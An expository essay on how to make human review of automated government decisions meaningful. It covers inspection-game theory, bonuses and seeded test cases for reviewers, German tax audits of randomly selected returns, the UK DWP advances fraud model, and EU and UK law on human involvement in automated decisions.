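Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from each other, while the other half could each pay to inspect one potential thief. A theft brought 5 points. The punishment was 6 points in half of the 30 rounds and 25 in the other half, and the order varied between groups. If everyone had played as the theory assumes, the heavier punishment would have cut inspections from 83 to 20 percent and left theft at 50 percent.

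Under the heavier punishment, inspectors inspected less, though the drop was smaller than predicted, and theft also became clearly rarer. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because they are not the perfect strategists the theory assumes. The experiment ran for thirty rounds among strangers in a laboratory, so it can't show what happens over ten years of budget cuts, and Tsebelis allowed that heavier fines reduce offending in the short run. But it is a reason not to tell a legislature that penalties make no difference, and it supports his warning that inspectors relax when punishment rises.

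### Fixing the probability in advance

The cycle in the game depends on the agency being free to cut reviews once claimants stop lying. Suppose instead that a law obliges it to review 21 percent of the claims that someone could gain from falsifying, whatever it finds. Lying then loses money on average, so the 10 percent of claimants who used to lie no longer have a reason to, even though the agency does almost the same number of reviews as before.

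von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a more general version, building on work by Michael Maschler in the 1960s. An inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods. If he commits himself to a random schedule, using something like a roulette wheel whose odds others can verify, he inspects with the same probabilities as he would without the commitment. The other side, however, now acts legally for as long as inspections remain.

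The condition "as long as inspections remain" matters because an employer who files wage records for the benefit agency can count the auditor's visits. If the auditor makes only one a year, the employer can safely cheat after it. Suppose the auditor can visit in any of twelve months, and an employer who cheats in the month of the visit loses three times what cheating would have gained. In von Stengel's solution, the visit has a 1 in 15 chance of falling in each of the first eleven months and a 4 in 15 chance of falling in the twelfth. The higher chance in the last month makes it less attractive to wait for the visit and cheat afterwards, but waiting still succeeds 11 times in 15.

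One visit is too few. If the auditor instead made a separate draw each month, with a probability just above 25 percent, the employer would never gain by cheating and could never conclude that the risk of a visit had passed. This would take about three visits a year on average. Similarly, if an agency uses up its 10,000 annual reviews by October and contractors or their staff can see this, p is effectively zero until January.

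Economists have long recognised the value of committing to an inspection strategy. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, show that the idea of an inspector who announces a strategy and is bound by it applies naturally to inspection problems. But an agency that binds itself can't respond as freely to what it finds. If it had promised not to change p until December, and a gang started filing thousands of false claims in March, it would serve claimants badly by keeping that promise. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, compare an authority that commits in advance with one that adjusts its enforcement to the actual level of offending, in cases where enforcement can also repair the harm.

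An agency can mostly avoid this conflict by committing to a minimum value of p. The temptation to review less when things look good undermines deterrence. A minimum removes that temptation but still allows extra reviews when things look bad. The agency still has to fund the minimum in years when officers detect almost nothing, either because the policy is working or because the officers have stopped looking.

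### Paying people to find rare errors

An officer who examines selected claims has to decide how hard to look. Let c be what a careful review costs her in effort, and suppose that a careful review catches every error while a careless one catches none. The agency pays her a bonus, B, for each error she catches. If a share e of the decisions are wrong, careful review earns her e × B per file on average, so it is worth her while only if

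B > c / e.

At an error rate of 1 percent, the bonus for each error must exceed 100 times what she would want for her effort, and at 0.1 percent, 1,000 times. If she would want $10, the agency has to offer more than $1,000 in the first case and more than $10,000 in the second. Praise, promotion and fear of dismissal can also serve as the bonus, but they must grow in the same proportion as errors become rarer.

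Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call a closely related problem the human-AI contracting paradox. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their work, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, says that the more reliable an AI system becomes, the harder and more expensive it may be to motivate people to oversee it. This is because a reviewer who checks nothing can still get good results when the machine is usually right.

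The cost of motivating careful review depends on what the agency pays for. An officer might review 3,300 files a year, of which 1 percent are wrong. If the agency pays her just over $1,000 for each error she catches, she earns about $33,000 in bonuses for catching all 33, which roughly compensates her for the effort. If the agency instead pays for correct final decisions, as it might if it judged her by the accuracy of her files, she could approve everything unread and still collect 99 percent of the money. Careful review would add only 33 correct decisions, so the agency would have to pay $1,000 for every correct decision to make the extra effort worth $33,000 to her. Her annual pay would then be about $3.3 million.

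Paying for caught errors is therefore much cheaper, but with $1,000 at stake, an officer will report errors in doubtful cases, and someone has to decide which of them are real. The agency also learns nothing about the errors she missed. It could have a colleague re-examine 5 percent of her files and punish her for anything she overlooked, but at an error rate of 1 percent, only one careless review in 2,000 would be punished, so the punishment would have to be more than 2,000 times as bad for her as the effort of a careful review.

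### Test cases with known answers

Seeded test cases make errors more common in the reviewer's queue and let the agency see which of the planted errors she misses. Suppose 2 percent of her files are tests that contain an error, and she can't tell them from real claims. If 0.1 percent of real claims contain an error, the tests raise the share of files with an error to about 2.1 percent, and the necessary bonus falls from 1,000c to about 48c.

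| Real error rate | Bonus needed without tests | Bonus needed with 2% tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33c | 20c |
| 1% | 100c | 34c |
| 0.1% | 1,000c | 48c |
| 0.01% | 10,000c | 50c |

As the software improves, the bonus in the last column approaches 50c but never exceeds it. The agency could pay only for the tests, at just over 50c each, to avoid all disputes about whether an error was real. Since tests make up one file in fifty, this would cost about 1c per file.

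Airports already test screeners this way through threat image projection, in which software inserts the picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Employers can therefore seed tests routinely even in very fast work. It is harder to show that screeners find more real weapons as a result, because nobody knows how many get through. Wolfe's searchers found more of the rare targets after bursts of frequent ones, but they also raised more false alarms.

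A benefit office could expect those false alarms too. If the agency rewards officers for catching tests and every test contains an error, an officer's safest strategy is to mark every decision wrong. The tests therefore have to include correct decisions, and officers have to be penalised for rejecting them. The agency can also use these tests to measure f, the rate at which its officers reject correct decisions.

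Staff will also try to recognise the tests, and a clerk has more clues than a screener with a few seconds per bag. An invented claimant may have an address that doesn't exist, payslips with suspiciously round numbers, or an employer who never answers the phone. If officers can easily spot the tests, they can study those files carefully and approve the others with little checking, and the necessary bonus goes back to c/e. The problem is worst for the kind of review that seems most useful, such as Ines's, which is good because she rings people up, since she can't ring an invented employer.

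The agency could instead test officers with real claims in which a long investigation found a mistake, changing the dates and names where that does no harm. It would have to keep finding new cases, or officers would tell each other about the old ones. Such cases also overrepresent the mistakes that investigators already know how to find, so an officer who catches 90 percent of the test mistakes may do worse on a kind that nobody has thought of.

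Tests also take time. In a queue with 10,000 real claims, a 2 percent seeding rate means about 204 tests, or roughly 100 hours of review at half an hour each, plus the work of preparing them. That seems a modest amount of time for a small random sample. If officers examined all million claims, the tests would take about 10,200 hours. And at a real error rate of 0.1 percent, an officer would find about twenty planted errors for every real one, and might start to see the review as mainly a test set by the employer.

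Another way to check effort is to give people the same file twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares this method with expert review of a sample of answers, for people who choose the better of two texts to help train language models. An expert may honestly disagree with the person being checked, but someone who works carefully should usually give the same answer twice. The study shows that if careful workers do, repeated items give a better estimate of effort than expert review does.

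That assumption is close to useless for people who review a machine's recommendations. A bored annotator who clicks at random will contradict herself, but Ruth will approve the same refusal on Monday and again in June. The agency could fix this by showing an officer the same file twice, with the recommendation "refuse" the first time and "grant" the second. An officer who approves both can't have relied on the contents of the file. Nobody needs to know the right answer for this test, but the agency must make sure that neither trial recommendation reaches the claimant.

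### Operators who would rather not find errors

Claimants and officers respond to whatever the agency sets up, but the agency, or the company that runs its software, has its own interests. If the operator can choose p, the chance of review, it has two reasons to keep it low. Reviews cost money, and the errors they uncover lead to repaid benefits, compensation and bad publicity.

An operator's published results may not reveal that it has cut the review rate. At the imaginary agency, officers who review 1 percent of claims find about 240 errors a year. If the operator cuts the rate to 0.1 percent, they find about 24, and the operator can state in its annual report that detected errors have fallen by 90 percent.

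The same problem arises when the errors are lies and an operator's reviews deter them. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that leaves monitoring to an agent and sees only how many offenders the agent catches. Suppose reviews always expose a lie. The operator then catches 100 liars whether it reviews 20 percent of claims and 500 people lie, or reviews 2 percent and 5,000 people lie. The authority can't tell which happened, so an operator that wants to save money will review 2 percent. In the model, when several levels of monitoring produce the same count, the authority can obtain only the lowest of them. Increasing the punishment can make this worse, because it lowers the highest level of monitoring the authority can obtain.

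If the agent strongly wants to reduce crime, the model gives the opposite result, and the authority can obtain only high levels of monitoring. Some fraud units may well resemble this agent, but an office could easily be eager to catch claimants and have no interest in catching the agency's own mistakes.

A legislature can remove the choice by fixing a quota, such as 10,000 reviews a year or 1 percent of every type of claim. This provides the commitment needed in the inspection game, and anyone can check it. But a quota fixes only p. At Ruth's speed of two seconds a file, one officer could complete all 10,000 reviews in under six hours. The operator would then have met its legal duty for the year with a detection rate near zero.

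An outside body can also select the cases. If the operator selects them, it may favour tidy files, or learn early which claims will be reviewed and give those to its best staff. The outside body should therefore make the draw after the software has decided, using a method that others can repeat, such as a published list of claims and a random number that nobody knew when the list closed. It also needs a complete list. An auditor can check the list against payments recorded in the accounts, but refusals leave no payment record, so an operator could omit awkward ones without anyone noticing.

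Neither measure guarantees that anyone reviews the selected claims properly. To check this, the outside body can re-examine a small share of them. If the error rate is 3 percent, 500 reviewed files will contain about 15 wrong decisions. If the officers work well, they will have caught about 12 of these, leaving three for the outside body to find. If they have been rubber-stamping, it will find about 15. Re-examining 500 files at half an hour each takes 250 hours, which is feasible even when the operator is large.

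Publishing the results of reviews makes them harder to ignore, as the Indonesian village heads who faced elections seem to have understood. But it matters which figure is published. If two agencies each review 10,000 claims and each decide 3 percent of claims wrongly, the one with careful reviewers might report 240 errors and the one with careless reviewers only 30. A newspaper that printed only those numbers would make the careless agency look better, and the careful one would have a reason to look less hard the next year.

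If both agencies also had to publish the share of seeded errors their officers caught, readers could estimate the true error rate in each agency's files. The careful agency found errors in 2.4 percent of its files and caught 80 percent of the seeded errors, while the careless one found errors in 0.3 percent and caught 10 percent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an estimated error rate of 3 percent for both. The outside body would have to write the seeded errors, because an operator could make its own easy to catch and report a high detection rate.

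Fines can follow the same principle. A regulator that fines an operator for every error its reviewers report gives it a financial reason to employ bad reviewers. If the regulator instead fines it for errors that the outside body finds and the operator's reviewers missed, the cheapest course is to find them first. The operator would still have to pay claimants what it owes them, so some managers would prefer to risk the errors turning up in the outside body's sample of 500.

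## What happened when governments selected cases for human review at random?

Outsiders rarely check the work of an operator's reviewers, but in 2020 the audit office of Rhineland-Palatinate, a state in western Germany, re-examined income tax returns that had been selected at random and sent to tax officials for a full review. The officials had mishandled 60 percent of them, according to Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020).

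### A legal duty to examine random tax returns

German tax offices run income tax returns through a filter that flags signs that the state could lose tax, such as a kind of income the taxpayer has never declared before or a figure far from last year's. If the filter flags nothing, the software can issue the assessment without any official having seen the return. Otherwise, an official checks the flagged points and is normally supposed to check only those.

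Sections 88(5) and 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, the general law on German tax procedure, govern this arrangement. Since parliament adapted the tax laws to digital processing in 2016, a filter must also, according to the auditors' summary of the rules, supply enough randomly selected cases for officials to examine comprehensively. Officials may not limit their examination of these cases to the points the filter flags. The authorities must also check regularly whether the filter achieves its purpose.

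The word "sufficient" allows for a range of percentages. Rhineland-Palatinate makes more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, and its tax authority at first selected 3 percent of them at random for full examination. From the 2018 tax year it cut the share to 2 percent, the same as in the other states, which reduced the number of full examinations from about 39,000 a year to about 26,000.

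The auditors visited the authority and four local tax offices and looked at 1,164 assessments of 468 taxpayers. Of these assessments, 488 had been selected at random for full examination, and the auditors found faulty handling in 293 of those. On balance, the offices had set the tax more than €175,000 too low, and they had not adequately checked almost €2.1 million of income and deductions.

The 60 percent includes cases in which the official failed to clarify the facts but the tax might still have been right, so it is not an error rate for tax bills. It does show that officials often failed to do the job the law gave them, and a second finding supports this. German taxpayers now mostly keep their receipts and send them only on request, so a full examination should often begin with a letter asking for them. Officials made any such inquiry in only one case in five. They skipped even simple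 checks on doubtful claims, such as how far a taxpayer lives from work or how many days a year she travels there.

The auditors saw no difference in the scope or depth of the work between the random cases and those in which officials only had to follow up the points raised by the filter. In the terms of the imaginary benefit agency example, the state had fixed the review probability but not the detection rate.

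The audit doesn't establish why officials worked this way, but their incentives are clear. The same people handled both kinds of case, and for most of their day they were rewarded for dealing with a few points and moving on. The nationwide rules didn't specify what a comprehensive examination involves, and an official decree stated only that it should go deeper. Many files also contained so few notes that nobody could reconstruct what the official had considered.

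Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) looked at a related task, deciding whether a taxpayer still belongs in the same risk class. Officials changed the class in 102 of 1,906 assessments. Because officials don't have to note that they made this check, the tax authority can't tell whether they confirmed the other 1,804 classes or never considered them.

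### How careless reviews made the filter look good

Working groups of the federal and state governments decide how to change the filter. They can rewrite its rules or add new ones for risks it has been missing. They rely on figures from the states on how often officials corrected what taxpayers declared and how many of those corrections began with something the filter had flagged. Most of these figures come from the random cases, because only random cases can reveal what the filter overlooks.

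Suppose that 2,600 of the 26,000 random returns contain an error for which the filter has no rule. If officials examine everything in the returns and catch 80 percent of these errors, they will report 2,080, and the working groups will know that they need new rules. But if officials check only what the filter flags, they will report almost none of these errors. Nearly every recorded correction will then have started with the filter, so it will seem to miss nothing because officials did not examine the random cases carefully.

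Poor records caused further problems. In almost 40 percent of the cases the auditors examined, staff had not correctly recorded the figures the taxpayer submitted. Officials had also changed entries without marking the change. If an official reduces a claim for travel costs from €3,000 to €1,000 without recording the original figure, the data will show only the €1,000. The tax bill is right, but the filter's designers can't learn from the correction.

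The state's own analysis relied mainly on the average extra tax that the random examinations brought in. The auditors thought the authority could learn very little from this, because an average doesn't show why officials changed an assessment. An extra €100 per case could come from many small mistakes about commuting or a few large ones about rental income, and each would require a different change to the filter. The auditors wanted the authority to study enough individual cases in detail.

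Reviewing more random cases would not have helped, because 26,000 superficial reviews already give a very precise estimate of how often superficial reviews find errors, rather than of the actual error rate. With a quarter as many cases, officials could have spent four times as long on each, and 6,500 careful reviews would still measure an 8 percent error rate to within about 0.7 percentage points. Deterrence would have suffered little, because even when 2 percent of taxpayers are selected each year, each can expect a random examination only once in fifty years.

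### The tax authority's reply

The authority replied that it had since taught its staff that random cases serve quality assurance as well as prevention, and that they should examine these cases fully, whatever the amount at stake. It said officials had handled most of the audited cases before this training and were already changing more assessments. The reply is fair, and an increase in changed assessments is the right sort of evidence, but the audit report gives no figures for it.

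The authority was less willing to change the rules. The auditors wanted written instructions requiring officials to request the necessary documents, apply no minimum amounts and stop accepting claims merely because they were "credible and plausible". The authority promised to review its instructions. The auditors also wanted heads of section to sign off the random cases, but the authority refused because the federal and state governments were already designing a nationwide system for such signatures, which would include its own sample. The authority also rejected the criticism of its analysis. When the auditors published their report, they treated their demands for full examinations, better data and better files as met or under way, and those for clearer instructions, closer supervision and detailed case studies as unresolved.

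Rhineland-Palatinate's auditors noted that their colleagues in Bavaria and Berlin had reached matching conclusions in 2018 and 2019. Bavaria's auditors returned to the subject in 2022. According to *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2023), by the Bavarian Supreme Audit Office (ORH), the state parliament asked the government to fix the defects in the risk system. In November 2022 the finance ministry replied that it had considered special quality teams for the random cases but decided against them, because there was no evidence across the states that such teams improve the work.

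The auditors pointed out that only North Rhine-Westphalia had such teams, so there could hardly be evidence from across the states. They asked the ministry to propose an alternative if it didn't want teams. In June 2023 the parliament's budget committee agreed with them and asked for a report by 30 November 2024 on concrete measures to improve the handling of random cases. Six years after the first Bavarian criticism, the government still had to tell parliament how it would get officials to properly examine the cases that the law told them to examine.

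The ministry still had a point about the evidence, because nobody seems to have tested whether quality teams, a second signature or clearer instructions would raise the detection rate. The states could test the teams cheaply by setting them up in some tax offices and comparing detection rates with the other offices, since auditors have already shown how to measure them.

### A control group that British staff can't recognise

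Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses randomly selected cases to test a fraud model and does not tell staff which cases those are. People who claim Universal Credit wait for their first payment and can ask for an advance to cover their bills. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. A machine-learning model scores requests before payment and sends those it predicts are high risk to an employee, who decides whether to pay.

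Staff also receive a random sample of the requests that the model predicts to be low risk. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's register of algorithms, the referral contains no risk rating and doesn't show the employee that a model produced it. An employee with Ruth's habits could still pay every request without reading it, but she would have no recommendation from the model to defer to.

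How well this works depends on the proportion of referrals that are high risk. If 95 of every 100 were, staff would soon learn to expect fraud, whatever information was left off the screen, but if half were low risk, they would have to examine each case. The register entry omits the scale of the model's use under an exemption in the freedom of information law, so outsiders can't tell which example is closer to the actual proportion.

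The department compares the share of high-risk requests that staff found fraudulent with the share in a random control group. In 2024–25 the share was 2.9 times as high among the high-risk requests, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment with the same title as the register entry. The claim that the model is about three times as effective as chance is based on this result.

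According to the assessment, the control group combines random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions", which is ambiguous. If that meant half of each, the ratio could never exceed 2. Even if staff found fraud in 29 percent of high-risk requests and in none of the low-risk ones, the mixed group would have a rate of 14.5 percent, and the model would be exactly twice as effective. To get 2.9, the department must either have drawn the same fraction of each group, say 1 percent, or have weighted the results afterwards. Either method would be sound, but the assessment should specify which one the department used.

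The assessment also doesn't give the two fraud rates behind the ratio. The model would be 2.9 times as effective if staff found fraud in 29 percent of high-risk requests and 10 percent of the control group, or if they found it in 2.9 percent and 1 percent. In the first case, 71 of every 100 people the model flagged would have made a legitimate request, compared with about 97 in the second.

The department estimates that fraud and error on advances cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25, or at most 7.5 percent of the money paid. If the control group's fraud rate was in the same range, a rough guess is that the high-risk group's rate was at most about 22 percent, so at least about 78 percent of flagged requests were legitimate. The true share could differ because the department's estimate measures money rather than the number of requests, and leaves out fraud that the department stopped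 before payment.

"Fraudulent" here means that an employee refused to pay. If staff miss a fifth of the frauds in each group, both rates fall by a fifth and the ratio between them stays the same. Wrongful refusals would lower the ratio and make the model look worse than it is. For example, if the true rates are 5.8 and 2 percent, and staff catch 80 percent of frauds but also refuse 1 percent of legitimate requests, the reported ratio falls from 2.9 to about 2.2. Wrongful refusals would also leave people without money they were entitled to ask for, and the ratio doesn't measure how often that happens.

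### What the department still can't measure

Oddly, given all this, the department doesn't know how much fraud there is in advances. Peter Schofield, then its most senior official, wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in December 2025 that it had no formal random enquiry programme to measure the share of advance requests that are fraudulent. Instead, it infers the level from its wider fraud statistics (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*).

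But the control group already contains random samples of both low-risk and high-risk requests. If the department knows each request's chance of selection, it can weight the results to estimate the share of all requests that are fraudulent. The samples may be too small, or a decision to refuse payment may be too rough a test for official statistics. The department could easily enlarge the samples. If about 3 percent of requests are fraudulent, some 4,500 random reviews, or about one in every 300 advances, would measure the share to within half a percentage point.

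The lack of a good estimate matters because the case for the model rests partly on how much fraud it prevents. According to the fairness assessment, the model helped cut advances fraud by more than half. Schofield's letter puts the model's direct saving at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused. By comparison, the National Audit Office reported around 100,000 fraudulent advances, worth £100 million to £150 million, over an 18-month period before the department tightened its controls.

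Most of the fall must therefore have come from something else, such as other checks or fraudsters who stopped trying. Schofield attributes it to the controls as a whole. Even the later trend is uncertain, because the department's estimate of £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 overlaps with the one for 2024–25. The model may still pick cases well, because even a tool that is three times as good as chance can find little of something that has become rare.

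The 2024–25 ratio may no longer be the latest. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July and published by the committee in September, concerns a later assessment by the department of the model's effectiveness.

### Whom the model sends to staff

The fairness assessment compares groups by how likely the model was to refer their requests to staff, and how likely staff were to refuse the referred requests. The table shows both relative to a comparison group, so 2 means twice as likely. The last column is the product of the two, which is how likely a request was to be referred and then refused, again relative to the comparison group.

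| Group | Compared with | Referral | Refusal once referred | Referral and refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.4 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
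| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but the older group made up only 0.1 percent of the data.

The department calls a result good if both measures move in the same direction. The model fails that test for people aged 55 to 65. It refers them nearly three times as often, but staff refuse a much smaller share of those referrals. The department accepts that the model isn't working as well as it should for older claimants and promises to retrain it.

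Couples pass the test because it checks only direction, and both of their figures are below 1. They should fail, because the model refers couples almost as often as single people, yet a couple's referral is only about a quarter as likely to be correct. If referrals are supposed to follow the risk of fraud, which is the aim of the assessment, the model refers far too many couples.

The result for non-UK nationals is harder to judge. Staff refused almost the same share of their referred requests as of UK nationals', which suggests that the model's referrals were about equally reliable for both groups. But if the rough guess above is right and most referred requests are legitimate, honest non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as honest UK nationals to have their payment held up. Both statements can be true, and people who disagree about whether the model is fair often have different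 ones in mind. A referral that ends in payment usually does little harm, since the median delay is one day, though a day can matter to someone who has asked for an advance to buy food.

The random sample could help here, but the assessment doesn't use it. The refusal figures come only from requests that the model marked as high risk, so they can't show how much fraud in each group was marked as low risk. The case against the model would be weaker if the low-risk sample contained as much fraud among UK nationals as among foreign nationals, but more fraud among UK nationals would mean that the model favoured them. The department would need a larger sample, because a few hundred requests contain too few frauds to compare the groups.

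Age is also the only legally protected characteristic in the analysis. The department uses answers to its optional equality questionnaire only if at least 70 percent of the people concerned have responded, and fewer than 70 percent of those the model referred had done so. These figures therefore don't show whether the model treats ethnic groups differently.

### Criticism and assurances

In its statement *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias" and wants the department to stop using any tool with unexplained disparities. The group also objects that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret and now withholds facts it used to publish.

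The charge of bias is well founded for older claimants and for couples, where the department's own figures support it, but it is too broad overall, since a difference in referral rates can reflect a difference in fraud. The complaint about secrecy is stronger. A department may have good reason to hide the signs of fraud that its model looks for, but it is much less clear how a fraudster would benefit from knowing the control group's fraud rate or size.

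The IMA, a public body that monitors the rights of European citizens in Britain, looked into the model and closed its inquiry in August 2026. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that officials showed the IMA classified information, which satisfied it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That finding covers the model's inputs but does not explain the 2.27 in the table, which describes its outputs. A model that does not use nationality can still produce such a figure from other details that differ between nationalities.

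Members of Parliament have also failed to obtain figures. In October 2026 one asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The minister provided none of these figures and replied that the department doesn't use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That reply is compatible with the department's use of the advances model, which refers payment requests to staff who check them.

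The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a second model, which would help to choose existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, a programme in which staff check claims at risk of being incorrect. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, which found that only 21 percent of these reviews identify a payment error. The department says that its staff will make every decision. A blind control group would show whether the new model improves on the 21 percent rate, and would be simplest to include from the start.

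### Canadian visas

Canada's visa tools automatically approve eligibility in routine cases. It is unclear whether officers recheck a random share of those approvals, how large any such share is, or what they have found. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making leaves the form of quality assurance largely open, so it doesn't resolve these questions. A high score for safeguards in an impact assessment wouldn't resolve them either, because the assessment records what a department has put in place, not how many errors its officers have caught.

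A random recheck of automatic approvals could find applicants whom the tool should not have approved, but it would miss routine applicants whom the tool wrongly sent to the slower human queue. Britain's official benefit samples similarly miss wrongly refused claims, because they leave out all refusals.

The officers would also have to work blind, as the British staff do. The department could mix 1,000 unlabeled routine files into the ordinary queue. If officers refused 20 of them, their decisions would differ from the tool's in 2 percent of routine cases. To judge whether that is a lot, the department could have a second officer decide the same files. If the two officers disagreed on 3 percent, the tool's decisions would match an officer's about as often as two officers' decisions match each other.

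### The German and British designs compared

The table compares the German and British arrangements. All five points remain unclear for Canadian visas.

| | Rhineland-Palatinate income tax | British advances model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out what the filter misses, and deter false returns | Compare the model with chance, monitor missed fraud and limit staff bias |
| Share reviewed at random | 2 percent, previously 3 | Withheld |
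| Blinding | None apparent, since random cases call for a different kind of examination | Staff see no risk rating and don't know that a model sent the case |
| Depth of review | Full examination by law, but inquiries in only one case in five | All available and relevant information, according to the department |
| Publication | Auditors publish faults in handling, while the law restricts details of the filter | A ratio and group disparities, without fraud rates or numbers of cases |

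Germany has a legal duty, a known quota and auditors who re-examine the files. Britain has none of these, but it uses blinding, which Germany does not. Blinding takes almost no resources and keeps the model's output from influencing the decisions meant to test it.

Germany can't simply copy this, because its random cases are meant to receive a fuller examination than ordinary ones, and officials have to know which cases need it. But the tax offices could put some of the cases the filter flagged as risky in the same queue for full examination, and hold back the filter's points until the official has recorded a first result. The authorities could then compare the two groups fairly.

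Britain's fairness assessment doesn't measure how carefully staff examined each request. It treats every refusal as proof of fraud and every payment as proof of honesty. German tax officials were also supposed to consider everything relevant. They usually hadn't, but their authority's own statistics didn't show this, and auditors found out only by examining 488 files. A similar re-examination of a few hundred British requests, including ones that staff paid, would show whether the 2.9 compares the model with the truth or only with what busy employees noticed.

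## Is it lawful and fair if chance decides who gets a human?

German tax law requires officials to examine a random share of returns, but few laws on automated decisions mention random selection. Most give people rights in their own individual cases. Reviewing a random 1 or 2 percent of decisions may not be enough to satisfy such a law, because no human would review most people's cases.

### What counts as human involvement

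The best-known of these laws is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Jotwell notes that many other jurisdictions have similar rules. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects, or similarly significant ones, such as the refusal of a benefit claim. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the processing is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards.

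Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, 2025) cites the European regulators' joint guidelines, which require human oversight to be more than "just a token gesture". Under those guidelines, an organisation can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement.

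In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to scores that other people act on. The case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company that predicts how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. SCHUFA supplied the score and a bank decided on the loan, so each could have said the other made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An agency whose officers nearly always follow the software could face the same argument, although in the SCHUFA case the score and the loan decision came from separate companies.

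Britain has loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that took full effect on 5 February 2026. According to *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, the law used to prohibit most solely automated decisions with significant effects but now generally allows them with safeguards. Restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the law-enforcement part of the amended Data Protection Act, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and the ICO describes the same test for other decisions.

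Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The article does not generally require them to check every output. It does for remote biometric identification, where two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This suggests that lawmakers chose not to require a check of each case for other high-risk systems.

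Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### What makes involvement meaningful

Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) calls a system "quasi-automated" if the people in it rubber-stamp the machine's decisions. His examples include social media moderation and border searches based on passenger records. Wagner would judge a person's involvement by her working conditions, such as how much time and support she has, whether she is qualified, what information she can see and whether she has the authority to change the result. He also considers her liability, because an organisation can use a powerless employee to take blame that belongs elsewhere.

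The Dutch regulator cites Wagner and discusses similar issues in more detail. Its 2025 text was a consultation draft, and the final guidelines followed in July, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). Under the draft, a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot consider facts that the algorithm ignores. For example, software may treat a very large amount as a sign of fraud when a person would see that somebody had misplaced a comma. An address field may be empty because the claimant lives at a protected address.

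Reviewers also need to be independent of the organisation's interests. In one of the draft's examples, an intermediary that handles claims for insurers tells its reviewers not to find for policyholders too often. Even if those reviewers were qualified and had enough time, they would be a poor safeguard.

Ines would pass these tests easily. Ruth, who spends two seconds on each refusal, would fail on time and information even though she has the authority to say no. But a court that looked only at how often each officer agreed with the software might miss the difference, since even a perfect reviewer would seldom disagree with it. To apply the SCHUFA test of whether someone draws strongly on a score, a court therefore needs evidence of how the reviewer reached her answer.

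Another Dutch requirement conflicts with blind review. In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), which advises the finance ministry on tax assessments, the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens argues that an official must know how the selection rule works. Otherwise, it says, she can't judge whether the rule's assumption holds for the person being assessed, and her involvement isn't meaningful. British staff who check benefit advances don't know that a model selected the case. Dutch rules don't apply to them, but a Dutch agency that copied the design could fail to meet this requirement.

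The objection is weak for cases drawn by lot, because random selection involves no assumption about the claimant that anyone could check. For cases flagged by a model, showing the official the rule only after she has recorded a first answer would serve both aims.

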